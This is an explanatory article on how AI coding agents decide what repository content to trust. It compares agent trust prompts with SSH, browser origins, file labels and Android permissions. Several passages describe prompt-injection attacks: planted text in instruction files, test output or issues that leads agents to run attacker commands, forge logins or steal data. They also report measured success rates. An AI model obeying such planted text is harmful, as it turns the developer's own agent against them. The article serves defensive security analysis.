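# Permission and trust models for AI coding agents that read repository content

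## What does a coding agent read in a repository, and why does it matter?

An AI coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a developer's request. Developers use these agents in repositories, the shared folders where software projects keep their code, and many different people may have written the files there. Some of the files can start programs on the developer's computer, and others contain text that can change what the model does next. A permission and trust model is the set of rules that determines which of those files a tool acts on and what the agent may do without asking. Most of the rules in use come from older software that also needed rules about what to trust, such as remote-login programs, web browsers and code editors.

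### Agent, harness and context

The model acts on the computer only by writing requests to use tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, carries out these requests and enforces whatever permissions apply. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which the model proposes a tool call based on its context, the harness runs the call, and the harness adds the result to the context. The context is all the text the model receives as input when it chooses its next step.

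Text that the agent reads early on is usually still in its context much later, when the model is choosing which command to run. The context holds the developer's request in the same sequence as the contents of files and the output of programs. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), which summarises a report from the security organisation OWASP, there is no reliable way to mark part of that sequence as commands and the rest as data. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text the agent reads can act as an instruction that its user never gave.

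### How other people's text gets into the folder

Most shared projects use Git, a program that tracks versions. Git stores a project as a chain of commits, each a snapshot of the files with an author's name, a date and a short message. A branch is a named line of commits that lets people work on a change without affecting the main version. Developers clone a project to copy its files and history onto their own machine, then pull to bring in commits that other people have added since.

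Someone without permission to change the project can make a fork (their own copy on a hosting service such as GitHub), commit a change there, and open a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to accept the change. If a maintainer merges the request, the change joins the main branch, and the next person to pull gets it. In the file, it looks no different from a line the project's founder wrote. Git's history records who committed what, but an agent that simply opens the file sees only the text.

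In a hypothetical case, a developer clones a date-parsing library and asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The repository has 400 files and 38 authors. An outside contributor made the last edit to its instruction file for agents. One directory contains a copied third-party library, and one settings file starts a helper program. The developer then pulls changes 20 times a month, and 2 of those pulls alter the settings file or the instruction file.

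### Three kinds of content

The settings file is project configuration, so the tool starts the program it names without a model first judging whether it should. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's code editor, names tasks, debugging and workspace settings as features that can execute code from a project. The same applies to repository files that configure MCP servers, which are helper programs or remote services that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. If a configuration file names a hostile program, that program may well run with the developer's access to the machine, however well the model resists manipulation.

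It also matters when an agent acts on what it reads. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws in Claude Code, reported to the company between mid-2025 and January 2026, that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, the tool read a project's settings at startup and acted on them before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Code editors handle this kind of content with workspace trust, a recorded decision to allow features that can run a folder's code.

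The harness automatically loads the instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, into the context. The file doesn't run anything by itself, but its purpose is to give the model instructions to follow. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Aletheia* that such files hold a project's conventions and its build and test steps, and that they affect which files an agent opens, which tools it runs, which services it contacts and what code it writes. Orders would be odd in a README but are normal in an instruction file, so a request to run some program before starting work could be a hostile addition or the project's real build step. Shi and colleagues argue that spotting a sensitive operation isn't enough, because honest projects need the same operations.

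A bad instruction can also persist across sessions. Anthropic lists CLAUDE.md among the places from which an injection would reload each time the agent starts. If the outside contributor to the date-parsing library made one bad edit to that file, the agent would load it in every session until somebody noticed and removed it.

Everything else is ordinary text that the agent reads on demand: source code and its comments, the README, the copied-in library, and the output of commands. By volume, this is nearly the whole repository. A comment carries less authority than an instruction file because it isn't a usual place for instructions, but both enter the same context, and nobody can know in advance which of the 400 files the agent will open. Agents also fetch text from outside the clone, such as bug reports. A README normally comes from the project's maintainers, but anyone with a GitHub account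 can write a bug report, as *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) points out.

Test output is unusual because it may not exist in any file until the test runs. Bouras and colleagues open with a scenario similar to the date-parsing one. A developer asks an agent to fix some failing tests, and a planted test file prints what looks like a routine maintenance notice, with an instruction to change an ordinary source file in a way that would let the attacker forge logins. A list of forbidden files or suspicious commands would not catch this, because editing source files is part of the task the developer gave the agent.

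A test is also a program, so the agent can do harm just by running it. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this separately from persuasion in *Beyond the Payload*. They planted data-stealing code in 20 real repositories and ran OpenAI's Codex agent, with the GPT-5.4 model, 1,920 times. The theft succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the agent was asked to run the tests, 24.9% when it was asked to install and build the project, and 8.6% when it was asked to fix a reported bug. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower bug-fixing rate to the agent inspecting code more selectively and executing less of it. The date-parsing developer's risk is probably somewhere between these rates, since an agent repairing a failing test will normally run it at least once. Adding security rules to the agent's context produced more warnings but no clear drop in thefts, often because the warning came after the code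 had run.

### Two reasons to control a read

One reason to stop an agent from reading a file is confidentiality. Anything that enters the context, such as the contents of a password file, may go to an outside company's servers, where the model runs, and a later command may leak it further. The other reason is integrity, since the file may contain text that shouldn't be able to influence what the agent does.

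Secrecy and integrity are easy to confuse, but they matter for very different files. A developer's password file is secret, but it is an unlikely place for malicious instructions because the developer wrote it. The README of a public library contains no secrets, yet the agent still shouldn't let its text determine which command to run next. A permission system that protects only secrets will therefore allow the very reads that matter for integrity.

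Anthropic launched Claude Code with reads allowed by default and approval required for writing files, running shell commands and using the network. That design is reasonable if the harm happens when the agent acts. But the text that led to a request may have been in the context for a while before the first approval prompt appears, and the developer has to judge the request rather than the text behind it.

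Many attacks involve both confidentiality and integrity, since prompt injection often aims to steal something. Help Net Security recounts the researcher Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Together, these let a single injected prompt turn an agent into a tool for theft. Access to private data is a confidentiality concern, and exposure to untrusted content is an integrity concern. An injection can also do damage without theft, as in the forged-login scenario, where the damage is a bad edit and nothing secret has to leave the machine. Bouras and colleagues design their defence to protect integrity, not confidentiality, and note that a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data.

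Integrity is harder to protect than confidentiality at the moment of reading. An agent can usually fix a test without reading the password file, but it can't do so without reading the test file. Protecting shared repositories therefore depends mostly on limiting what the agent may do once strangers' text is in its context. Some proposals do this with integrity labels, which record how far the source of a piece of data may influence the agent's actions.

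### How often does planted text steer an agent?

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted 314 malicious instructions in the instruction files of sample projects, then gave two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, the routine task of reorganising code. The tools ran the attacker's command in 41% to 84% of cases, depending on the tool, model and project. People quote the 84% figure most often.

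Several features of the test pushed that number up. Liu and colleagues switched on automatic approval of every command, and their standard request told the agent to follow the file they had poisoned. In a smaller trial with 20 attacks, though, requests that did not mention the file gave much the same result. The framing of the planted instruction mattered more, as two weaker versions succeeded 0 and 1 times out of 20. Liu and colleagues also ran each test only once, on models from the first half of 2025, so the figure is out of date.

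In May 2026 Anthropic reported much lower figures for its model Claude Opus 4.7. About 0.1% of single attacks succeeded, and around 5–6% did when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt along the way. These figures can't be compared directly with the 84%, because they come from a general benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, without the poisoned instruction files and automatic approval that Liu and colleagues used. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, did far worse on a Gray Swan benchmark, at 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, though that may not have been the same test.

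Anthropic has since dropped the benchmark behind the Opus 4.7 figures because its models were scoring at or near the maximum, so the results could no longer be used to compare them. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results specifically for coding. An automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In the table, probes are an extra safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. All four models ran with extended thinking.

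| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

The first row shows how much the choice of test matters. Opus 4.8's rate per attempt here is about 70 times the 0.1% that the earlier Opus 4.7 scored on the older benchmark, but because the tests differ, this doesn't mean the newer model was 70 times worse.

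The drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is better evidence of improvement, since both faced the same scenarios. But Gray Swan's attacker had trained on an earlier set of models, so part of the drop may only mean that old attacks work less well on the new model. The successes also look clustered. If every attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.56% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. So a few situations are much more vulnerable than the average, and a developer can't easily tell whether theirs is one of them.

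Results also vary widely between companies and set-ups. On another benchmark in the same system card, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, compared with 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. The GPT figures are Anthropic's measurements of a competitor's models, so they call for some caution. Bouras and colleagues planted instructions in README files, instruction files, source files, test output and reusable prompt files called skills. Under the three permission schemes they compared with their own, the injected action ran in 33 to 47 of 75 runs (44% to 63%). In *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents in general, attacks through repository links succeeded 4 times out of 4 on four of the five models and 2 out of 4 on Claude Opus 4.6. Four attempts per model are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that such attacks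 still worked in the spring of 2026.

Researchers built all of these attacks. Nakibly and Babo looked for real ones by searching about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that people can't see on the page but agents receive. They found 43 attacks, roughly one in 3.3 million items. The READMEs of two million popular repositories contained four. When they replayed the 43 attacks against five recent models, four models never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, complied with 8 of the 43, or 19%. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted partly by returning no answer in 22 cases, which also blocked the legitimate task.

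These counts are reassuring about READMEs but less so about other files. Nakibly and Babo looked only for hidden text and did not search source code or agent instruction files, so there is no comparable count for the kind of file that Liu and colleagues poisoned. Rarity is also less reassuring in a popular project, because one planted passage reaches everyone who clones it, and the attacker doesn't need to compromise any particular machine. If 10,000 agents read the same well-made attack and each followed it 0.18% of the time, the rate for Opus 5 with probes, a single merged pull request would compromise about 18 machines. The real rate could easily be higher or lower than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

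## How do SSH, browsers and operating systems decide what to trust?

SSH, the usual tool for logging in to remote computers, records the identity of each machine it connects to. Web browsers separate content according to the site that served it. Operating systems label downloaded files, and phones require the user's permission before an app can use the camera. Each design depends on an assumption about what it trusts and fails when that assumption is false.

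### Trust on first use in SSH

SSH (Secure Shell) makes an encrypted connection between a user's computer, the client, and another computer, the server. Developers use it to clone and pull repositories from hosts such as GitHub. Encryption doesn't help if the server is an impostor, so each SSH server has a host key with a private half, which it keeps secret, and a public half, which it sends to anyone who connects. The server can prove that it holds the private half, but the client still has to work out whether the public half belongs to the server the user asked for.

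Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture*, set out two ways to do this. A certification authority, which is an organisation the client already trusts, can confirm which key belongs to which host name. Alternatively, the client can keep its own list of host names and keys. With a list, connections go like this:

1. The user connects to a server for the first time. The client looks for the host name in its list and finds nothing.
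2. The client shows a fingerprint, a short string computed from the server's public key, and asks whether to continue. The user is supposed to compare it with a fingerprint obtained some other way, such as over the telephone.
3. If the user agrees, the client stores the key next to the host name.
4. On later connections, the client compares the server's key with the stored one. If they match, it connects without asking.
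5. If the keys differ, the client shows a warning and refuses to connect. The user has to remove or replace the stored key to get through.

These are the default settings of OpenSSH, the most common SSH program, according to Arch Linux's copy of its manual. Under a stricter setting, the client never adds keys, so the user has to add every new host by hand. A looser setting skips the question in step 2 but still refuses a changed key. The loosest setting adds new keys without asking and allows connections with changed keys, with some restrictions.

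*Perspectives* (Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, 2008) called this practice trust on first use, and seems to be the earliest paper to use the term formally. It identified two weaknesses. A user who accepts the first key unchecked has no protection against an attacker who is already on the network. And when a key changes later, the user still has to work out whether the change is genuine. Many users don't check the first key, and Gutmann (2011) mentions anecdotal evidence that most don't.

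This protects the user if the first connection reached the real server. A later impostor won't have the server's private key, so step 5 will catch them. If the first connection reached an impostor, the client stores the impostor's key under the server's name. It then silently accepts later connections to the impostor and warns the user only when they reach the real server.

The designers knew about this gap. Ylonen and Lonvick recommend that clients not normally allow an unchecked first connection by default. They kept the option because no widely used system for certifying host keys existed, and because the group behind the standard believed that security tools do no good if people won't use them. Even an unchecked connection protects against passive eavesdropping, unlike connections made with the older login programs. Ylonen and Lonvick described the option as a transitional aid, but nearly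 twenty years later OpenSSH still asks the user to approve unknown keys by default.

### A second opinion on keys

Wendlandt and colleagues proposed to give the client more evidence. At least five servers, called notaries, would regularly connect to SSH servers and websites from different parts of the internet, and record which key each one presented and when. A client that met an unknown or changed key could then query several notaries for their records. An attacker on a café's Wi-Fi can show a false key to the café's customers, but the notaries connect by other routes and receive the real one. The attacker can't forge the notaries' answers either, because each notary signs its own.

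The client needs a rule for turning these answers into a decision. Suppose it asks *n* notaries and sets a threshold *q*. A key has a quorum at time *t* if at least *q* of the *n* notaries report it as the server's key at that time. It has a quorum duration of *d* if it had a quorum at every moment from *t* − *d* to *t*. One suggested policy sets *q* at three-quarters of *n* and requires a duration of more than a day. With eight notaries, at least six must have reported the key at every moment for more than a day.

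Raising either number improves security but can block legitimate connections. An attacker who controls the server's own network link can show every notary a false key, and the client is then safe only if the attack is shorter than *d*. But a long *d* also makes the client distrust genuine new keys. A high *q* lets a few failures block a connection. In the example with eight notaries, an attacker who disabled three of them could stop any new key from reaching a quorum, even if the attacker couldn't intercept the user's traffic.

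Wendlandt and colleagues found that one notary could check several million hosts a day, and they used a modified OpenSSH for nearly a year with negligible delay. Notaries make a false key at first contact much easier to detect, but they can confirm only that other observers see the same key, so a criminal's server that shows everyone the same key would pass.

### When the key changes for an honest reason

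Trust on first use assumes that a genuine server's key doesn't change. That assumption failed in March 2023 for GitHub, which runs one of the most widely used SSH servers in software development. GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023) explains that the company found one of its private host keys had been briefly exposed in a public repository, apparently by accident. It replaced the key at about 05:00 UTC on 24 March. Clients that had stored the old key refused to connect and warned of a possible attack, although GitHub knew of none.

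Users couldn't tell from the warning whether the key had been legitimately replaced or they were under attack. On a mailing list for Perl developers, Dave Mitchell asked whether GitHub had changed its key or someone was intercepting his connection. Mottram (2023), in *Re: github changed ssh key?*, replied with a link to GitHub's announcement. This answered the question, but the evidence came from a website and a colleague, while SSH provided only the warning. Notaries might not have helped much, since a policy requiring them to agree on a key for a day would have rejected the new one until the next day.

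The same incident also shows that a host's private key has to stay secret as well as stable. Before GitHub replaced the exposed key, anyone who had copied it and could intercept a user's connection could have posed as GitHub without triggering a warning, because the client would have found a match. GitHub had no reason to believe that anyone had done so.

OpenSSH handles planned key changes better. According to the manual hosted by Arch Linux, a server that the client already trusts can announce additional keys, and the client can store them before the server retires the old one. But this requires time to prepare, and a leaked key must be retired immediately.

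A matching key also doesn't verify the content the server sends. When the developer in the date-parsing example clones the library over SSH, a match is good evidence that the files came from GitHub, but it is no evidence about what the 38 authors put in them.

### Origins in the browser

A single web page may contain text from one server, images from another and scripts (small programs that run inside the page) from several more. The browser therefore needs a unit of trust smaller than the whole web and larger than one file.

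That unit is the origin, which *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines by three parts of a web address: the scheme (such as http, or https for encrypted connections), the host (the full name of the server) and the port (a number that identifies a service on that server). Two pages have the same origin only if all three match. The path after the host name makes no difference. The scheme matters because an attacker on the network can alter an unencrypted page. If the http and https versions of a site shared an origin, the altered page could access the encrypted one.

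The same-origin policy lets scripts freely use content from their own origin but generally stops them from reading content from another. This is why a script on a news site can't read the messages that the user has open in a webmail tab. A page can still show images from other origins, display another site in a frame, and send requests to other servers, which hyperlinks depend on.

A page can also import a script from another server. The script then runs with all the page's privileges, whoever wrote it. Barth explains that importing a script means trusting whatever its address returns.

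An HTML page or script has its origin's full authority, while an image has none, so a site can limit the danger of strangers' uploads by serving them only as images. If the site carelessly inserts strangers' text into its own pages, the browser may run part of that text as a script. This flaw, called cross-site scripting, resembles prompt injection, but a careful web developer can reliably prevent it by marking the text so that the browser displays it without running it.

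Browsers treat everything an origin serves as if one party were answerable for it. Barth points out that this is false at many universities, where students publish personal pages under one shared host name, such as example.edu, so pages by different authors have the same origin. The university can protect its grades system by putting it on a separate host, but the students remain exposed to one another. Barth calls the size of an origin partly "a historical artifact" of how the web developed.

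Barth warns that giving a privilege to one page and withholding it from others in the same origin doesn't fix this, because the browser doesn't isolate those pages from each other, so a page without the privilege can usually get it through one that has it. Designers should grant a privilege to the whole origin or not at all.

Files on the user's disk have never fitted this scheme well. They have no server, and browsers historically gave them a lot of power. Barth reports that some browsers successfully based privileges on directories, but few others adopted the approach. The safest option was to treat every file as its own origin. This makes the browser's model hard to copy into a coding tool, because a cloned repository is a directory of local files that have to work together.

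### Camera and location permissions

Users decide whether a website may use the camera or learn their location, because the same-origin policy doesn't cover these permissions. When a page requests the camera, the browser shows a prompt that names the site. It records the answer by origin, so if the user agrees, other pages in the same origin can use the camera too. In the university example, allowing one student's page would allow every student's page on that host.

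Browsers require an extra step before an embedded page can request some permissions. Suppose a shop's website shows another company's map in a frame. By default, the map can't request the user's location, even if the user has already given the shop access to it. The shop has to delegate the permission by naming it in the code that embeds the frame, and it can't delegate access it doesn't have. The user's decision then effectively covers the second company because the shop chose to include it.

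Chrome lets the user allow a site to use the camera for the current visit only or on every visit. The user can withdraw a permission in the settings, and Chrome removes permissions from sites the user hasn't visited for some time. But Chrome doesn't ask the user again when a site with lasting permission completely rewrites its pages or imports a new script from another company.

### Labels on downloaded files

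The operating system can't tell from a file's contents where the file came from, so Windows uses a label called the Mark of the Web. *Mark of the Web* (Stevens, 2025) describes how browsers save this label with each download and how Outlook does the same for email attachments. The label is stored in a hidden stream alongside the file's contents. It records a zone number for the source, such as 3 for the internet, and, since Windows 10, the address the file came from.

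The mark changes what happens when the user opens the file. According to Microsoft's support page *Information about the Attachment Manager in Microsoft Windows*, Windows may show a warning or block the file, and Office may open a document in Protected View, a read-only mode that can disable macros (small programs inside documents). Windows checks a downloaded program's reputation and signature, runs any registered virus scanners and asks the user to confirm. Eric Lawrence, a Microsoft engineer, describes these checks on his blog text/plain (2016) and notes that Windows skips them when someone starts the program from a command window. Coding agents normally start programs from a command line, so the mark would offer them little protection even if it were present.

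If a file comes from a trusted site through a link on an ordinary web page, Windows normally records the less trusted of the two sources. *Mark-of-the-Web* (text/plain, 2022) describes a similar rule for files on a network drive. A mark from the internet lowers the trust of a file on a trusted drive, but marking a remote file as local can't raise its trust. Otherwise, an attacker could make a file more trusted by attaching a favourable label.

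The weakness is that the mark can disappear. On the 2016 page, which he has since updated, Lawrence lists many ways for this to happen:

- Some programs never write it. The download tool curl doesn't, and two Microsoft mail programs that Lawrence tested marked an attachment when the user saved it but not when the user dragged it to a folder.
- Some disks can't store it. Copying a file to a USB stick in the older FAT32 format removes the mark.
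- Archives can hide it. A program that unpacks a marked ZIP file has to copy the mark to every file inside. Windows Explorer did this, but version 15.14 of the popular program 7-Zip did so unreliably, and version 22 made it optional.
- The user can remove it with an "Unblock" button. Since early 2023, Windows 11 has also removed it once a program has passed the reputation check.

Microsoft has closed some gaps. On Windows 11, for example, files inside a marked disk image now inherit its mark. But programs can also check for the mark incorrectly. In February 2024, Microsoft fixed a flaw in how Windows handled internet shortcut files. The code looked for the mark directly instead of using the Windows function that determines a file's zone. A shortcut on an attacker's network drive had no mark, so Windows didn't show an important warning.

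File labels therefore depend on every program that handles a file to write, keep and check the label properly. A single program that drops the label can undo the work of the others, because Windows usually treats an unmarked file on the local disk as local and so lets it do more. Browsers handle missing information more safely, because Barth's rules give content with no usable origin a new identity that matches nothing else, which normally reduces what the content can do. Lawrence calls the Mark of the Web "valuable, but fragile", and the fragility probably matters more for a repository, since Git generally doesn't write the mark on the files it clones.

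macOS has a similar label called the quarantine attribute. Browsers and mail programs attach it to downloads, and it records which program fetched the file and when. When the user first opens a quarantined app, macOS's Gatekeeper feature checks the developer's signature and whether Apple has scanned the app for known malware. It then asks the user to confirm, and doesn't ask again about that copy. The attribute can be missing for much the same reasons. Command-line download tools generally don't add it, some unpacking programs don't copy it to the extracted files, and users can delete it.

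### When Android asks

Android shows how much the timing of a permission request can matter. Before version 6.0, released in 2015, Android listed an app's permissions at installation, and users had to accept them all or do without the app. They couldn't, for example, install a torch app but refuse it access to their contacts, and they had to decide before seeing what the app did.

Apps built for Android 6.0 or later must request sensitive permissions while they run. A map app, for example, can request the user's location when the user taps a button to find nearby shops. The user can refuse and keep using the rest of the app, or grant the permission and withdraw it later. Android 11, released in 2020, added one-time permissions and began to remove permissions from apps that the user hadn't opened for months. Android still grants less sensitive permissions, such as internet access, at installation.

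Asking later gives the user better information because the request appears next to the feature that needs it. It also interrupts the user more often, and it helps only if people read what they approve. An app can request a permission at a sensible moment and then use it for something else, so even a well-timed request can't guarantee how the app will use the permission.

Android also applies a form of trust on first use to an app's developer. When the user installs an app, Android records the key that signed it and refuses any update signed with an unrelated key. An update with an accepted signature keeps the permissions the user has already granted. This protection depends on the developer remaining trustworthy and keeping the signing key safe, because the next version may contain entirely different code.

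### Five questions for comparing them

Five questions help compare these systems: what identity does the system trust, who vouches for it, when does the user decide, what does a "yes" cover, and what ends it? For file labels, a "yes" means opening the file despite the warning.

| System | Identity | Who vouches for it | When the user decides | What a "yes" covers | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
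| SSH | A host name and its key | Nobody, unless the user checks the fingerprint | At first connection, and after a key change | Later connections to that host | A changed key, or the user deleting the record |
| Browser permissions | Scheme, host and port | For https, an authority that certifies control of the host name | When a page requests the device | The whole origin, plus any embedded pages it delegates to | The end of the visit, the user's settings, or disuse |
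| Mark of the Web | The zone that a file came from | The program that saved the file | When opening the file | That copy of the file | A new download with a new mark |
| macOS quarantine | A downloaded file and, for apps, the developer's signature | The downloading program for the label, and Apple for apps it has checked | When first opening the file | That copy of the file | A new download, or Apple withdrawing its approval |
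| Android before 6.0 | An app and its signing key | The developer's signature | At installation | Every permission on the list | Removing the app |
| Android 6.0 and later | An app and its signing key | The developer's signature | When the app requests a sensitive permission | One permission or a related group | The user's settings, the end of a single use, or disuse |

Nearly all the entries under "who vouches for it" concern where something came from or who controls it. A website's certificate shows that its holder controls the host name, and a developer's signature shows who released an app. Apple's malware scan looks at the content, but it can catch only what Apple knows how to recognise. None of these checks shows that a paragraph in a README is safe for an agent to follow.

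The systems also treat new content differently. With SSH, browser permissions and Android, anything new from the same identity is covered by the earlier decision. A file label applies to only one copy, so the user is asked again after downloading the file again through a browser, even if it hasn't changed. Repeated prompts could be annoying for a file that changes every day, but they would catch a bad update that the other systems would let through.

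In the date-parsing example, if GitHub's key stays the same, SSH will accept all 20 of the month's pulls without prompting the user, including the 2 that change the settings file or the instruction file.

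## What do the trust prompts in today's coding tools control?

After a developer clones the date-parsing library over SSH, the next check usually comes when they open its folder in a code editor or start a coding agent there. Many of these tools can now ask whether the user trusts the folder. The answer mainly determines whether the tool applies the project's configuration and runs the programs listed in it. It has much less effect on what the agent may read.

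### How VS Code came to ask about authors

VS Code can run a project's code in ways that aren't obvious to the user. For example, a build task may run before a debugging session. A linter, which checks code for errors and style, may load from the project's folder instead of the user's own installation, so a simple edit can start a malicious one. In *Workspace Trust*, Dias (2021) explains how Microsoft's VS Code team tried three ways of asking for permission in turn.

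At first, the team added a separate prompt for each danger. The extension for Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable code, warned that scripts inside a notebook could run. The extension for the linter ESLint needed its own dialog because ESLint ran as soon as the project loaded. Users saw several slightly different prompts, none of which covered the whole project. The team also had to write another prompt whenever someone found a new weakness, an approach Dias calls "a losing battle".

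The team then designed a single trust decision for the whole folder and tried to make it unobtrusive. VS Code would open a new folder in restricted mode, show this with a small icon, and ask for trust only when a feature needed it. Test users ignored the notification and missed the icons, and very few granted trust. In user studies, people thought they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it.

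When Microsoft released the feature in VS Code 1.57 in June 2021, a large dialog appeared as soon as the user opened a new folder. It asked, "Do you trust the authors of the files in this folder?" Visual Studio Magazine (2021) quoted Microsoft's reasoning that the dialog let users decide early and understand the effect of their decision. Dias adds that the question is about authors because VS Code can't tell whether code is malicious or where it came from, but the user often knows. His examples are the user, the user's company, a friend and a stranger on the internet.

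The question is easy to answer when a folder has one author, but the date-parsing library has 38, and the developer has probably never heard of most of them. The developer might trust some of them and not others, but the dialog allowed only a yes or no answer.

### Why the dialog went away

Five years later, Microsoft stopped showing the dialog upfront by default. *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026), Microsoft's release notes for 24 June 2026, reports that new folders now open in restricted mode with a banner at the top of the window. Microsoft says the dialog had interrupted users before they could look at a folder's contents. GitHub (2026) summarised the change as letting users browse a folder first and trust it later. Users who prefer the dialog can turn it back on.

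Users can now make a more informed decision because they can look through the files first. But the new default is close to the design that failed in testing before 2021, and the release notes include no test results to show that people will respond differently this time. The banner is harder to miss than an icon. Agents also don't work in restricted mode, so a developer who opened the folder to use one will soon notice the restriction, but will also have a strong reason to click "Trust" without looking at anything.

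By 2021, Dias had already turned off the dialog, marked one folder for Microsoft's code as trusted, and put everything else in a folder that stayed restricted. Some of his colleagues also hid the banner, but he kept it as a reminder to be careful with code from the internet.

### What restricted mode turns off

Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, the current documentation, lists the features that restricted mode disables or limits:

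- **Agents** don't run at all. This also applies in the Agents window, a companion window for managing agent sessions.
- **The terminal** stays closed unless the user trusts the folder, because a shell can run code that it finds in the current folder.
- **Tasks and debugging** require trust first. VS Code asks for it even when the user only wants to see the list of tasks.
- **Workspace settings** that could cause harm have no effect, such as a setting that names the program to use as a linter.
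- **Extensions** don't run unless their makers have declared support for restricted mode. Some run with fewer features. The built-in PHP extension, for example, ignores a project's choice of PHP program.

The user can still browse and edit the files. Adding an untrusted folder to a trusted workspace with several folders puts the whole workspace into restricted mode.

These protections have some gaps. A malicious extension can ignore restricted mode, since nothing forces it to comply. VS Code also automatically trusts some environments, such as GitHub Codespaces, which are development machines that GitHub hosts. Microsoft reasons that users should already have a high level of trust in these managed environments. A hosted machine keeps a hostile program away from the developer's laptop, but the repository still has the same authors, and the agent can read their text without any trust prompt.

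Answering "yes" once restores all the disabled features and covers any MCP servers configured in the project's own files. VS Code may ask separately about servers configured elsewhere. According to the same documentation, trust permits access or execution but doesn't mean that every result is safe.

Restricted mode is a strong defence against prompt injection while it is on, because no agent is running for hostile text to influence. Microsoft advises users to stay in it until they have reviewed the project for malicious content, but few developers are likely to do that. The date-parsing developer would have to read 400 files, including the copied-in library, without an agent's help before asking the agent to fix one test.

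### Trusting everything below a folder

VS Code keeps a list of folders that the user trusts. A user who trusts a parent folder also trusts everything inside it, including projects added later. Microsoft suggests keeping trusted repositories in one parent folder and unfamiliar ones in another. With this setup, a repository's location on disk determines whether VS Code will run its code.

The 2021 dialog had a checkbox for trusting the parent folder. Dias reports that developers generally kept all their source code in one main folder they trusted, so the checkbox let them answer once and rarely see the dialog again. The checkbox also made choosing where to clone a project a security decision. If the date-parsing developer had ticked it for their main code folder, the library would have opened with every feature enabled and no prompt.

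In the June 2026 release, Microsoft removed a similar button, "Trust Parent", from the page where users manage trust. It looked just like the "Trust" button beside it, so users could easily trust more folders than they meant to. They can still add a parent folder by typing its path.

Other tools have the same feature, but Claude Code limits it in the user's home folder, which normally contains all their projects. Anthropic says that if the user starts Claude Code there, the trust lasts only for that session.

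In VS Code's trust dialog, users decide whether they trust the files' authors, but the editor records that decision as a folder path. The path identifies only where the files are, so VS Code can't later check the user's judgement about the authors. An SSH client, by contrast, can compare a server's key with the one it stored.

### Cursor and Zed chose opposite defaults

Cursor is a code editor based on VS Code whose main feature is an agent. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (September 2025) reported that Cursor shipped with workspace trust switched off. A hostile project could therefore include a task that ran as soon as the developer opened the folder, whereas VS Code would have blocked the task until the developer granted trust. Cursor responded that users could turn the feature on themselves and that it would publish updated guidance.

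A year later, as of September 2026, Cursor's *Agent Security* still describes workspace trust as disabled by default. It warns that restricted mode breaks AI features and recommends a basic text editor for untrusted repositories. An older version of the page gave much the same explanation and added that restricted mode also breaks other features Cursor's users typically want.

This makes some sense, because a mode without the agent isn't much use to someone who chose Cursor for its agent. But the advice only helps developers who know that a repository is untrusted before they open it. By default, Cursor asks for approval before the agent runs terminal commands, changes configuration files or connects to an MCP server. Those prompts apply to the agent's actions, so they wouldn't stop a task that the editor starts by itself.

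Zed, another code editor, announced in December 2025 that it would adopt a stricter default and open new projects in restricted mode (Swanson, 2025, *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default*). Aaron Portnoy of the security company Mindgard had reported that opening a project or one of its files could make Zed run programs named in the project's settings before the user could review them. Swanson argues that a product's maker should carry the initial burden of security, because developers who have to search through settings for a safe configuration will often give up.

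### Six tools compared

The table adds Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, three agents that developers often run from a terminal. It is based on the makers' documentation, which for these three is Anthropic's security page, OpenAI's *Config basics* and Google's *Trusted Folders*. The date beside each tool is the date of its documentation.

| Tool | Is trust on by default? | What does the user trust? | What does an untrusted folder still allow? | May the agent read there? | How does the tool store the decision? |
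|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code (November 2026) | Yes | A folder and everything below it | Browsing, text editing and some extensions | No, because agents don't run | In a list of trusted folders |
| Cursor (September 2026) | No | A workspace, if the user turns the feature on | Restricted mode, which breaks AI features | Yes by default; restricted mode breaks the agent | *Agent Security* doesn't say |
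| Claude Code (November 2026) | Yes, in interactive sessions | The folder where the session starts | The security page describes no restricted mode | The security page doesn't say | Per folder, except for the home folder |
| Codex (May 2026) | Yes, for project configuration | A project | The agent, with the user's own configuration | Yes; the listed restrictions don't cover reading | Per project |
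| Gemini CLI (August 2026) | No | A folder, or its parent and everything below | The agent, without project settings or MCP servers | Yes, but each tool call needs approval | In a file in the user's home folder |
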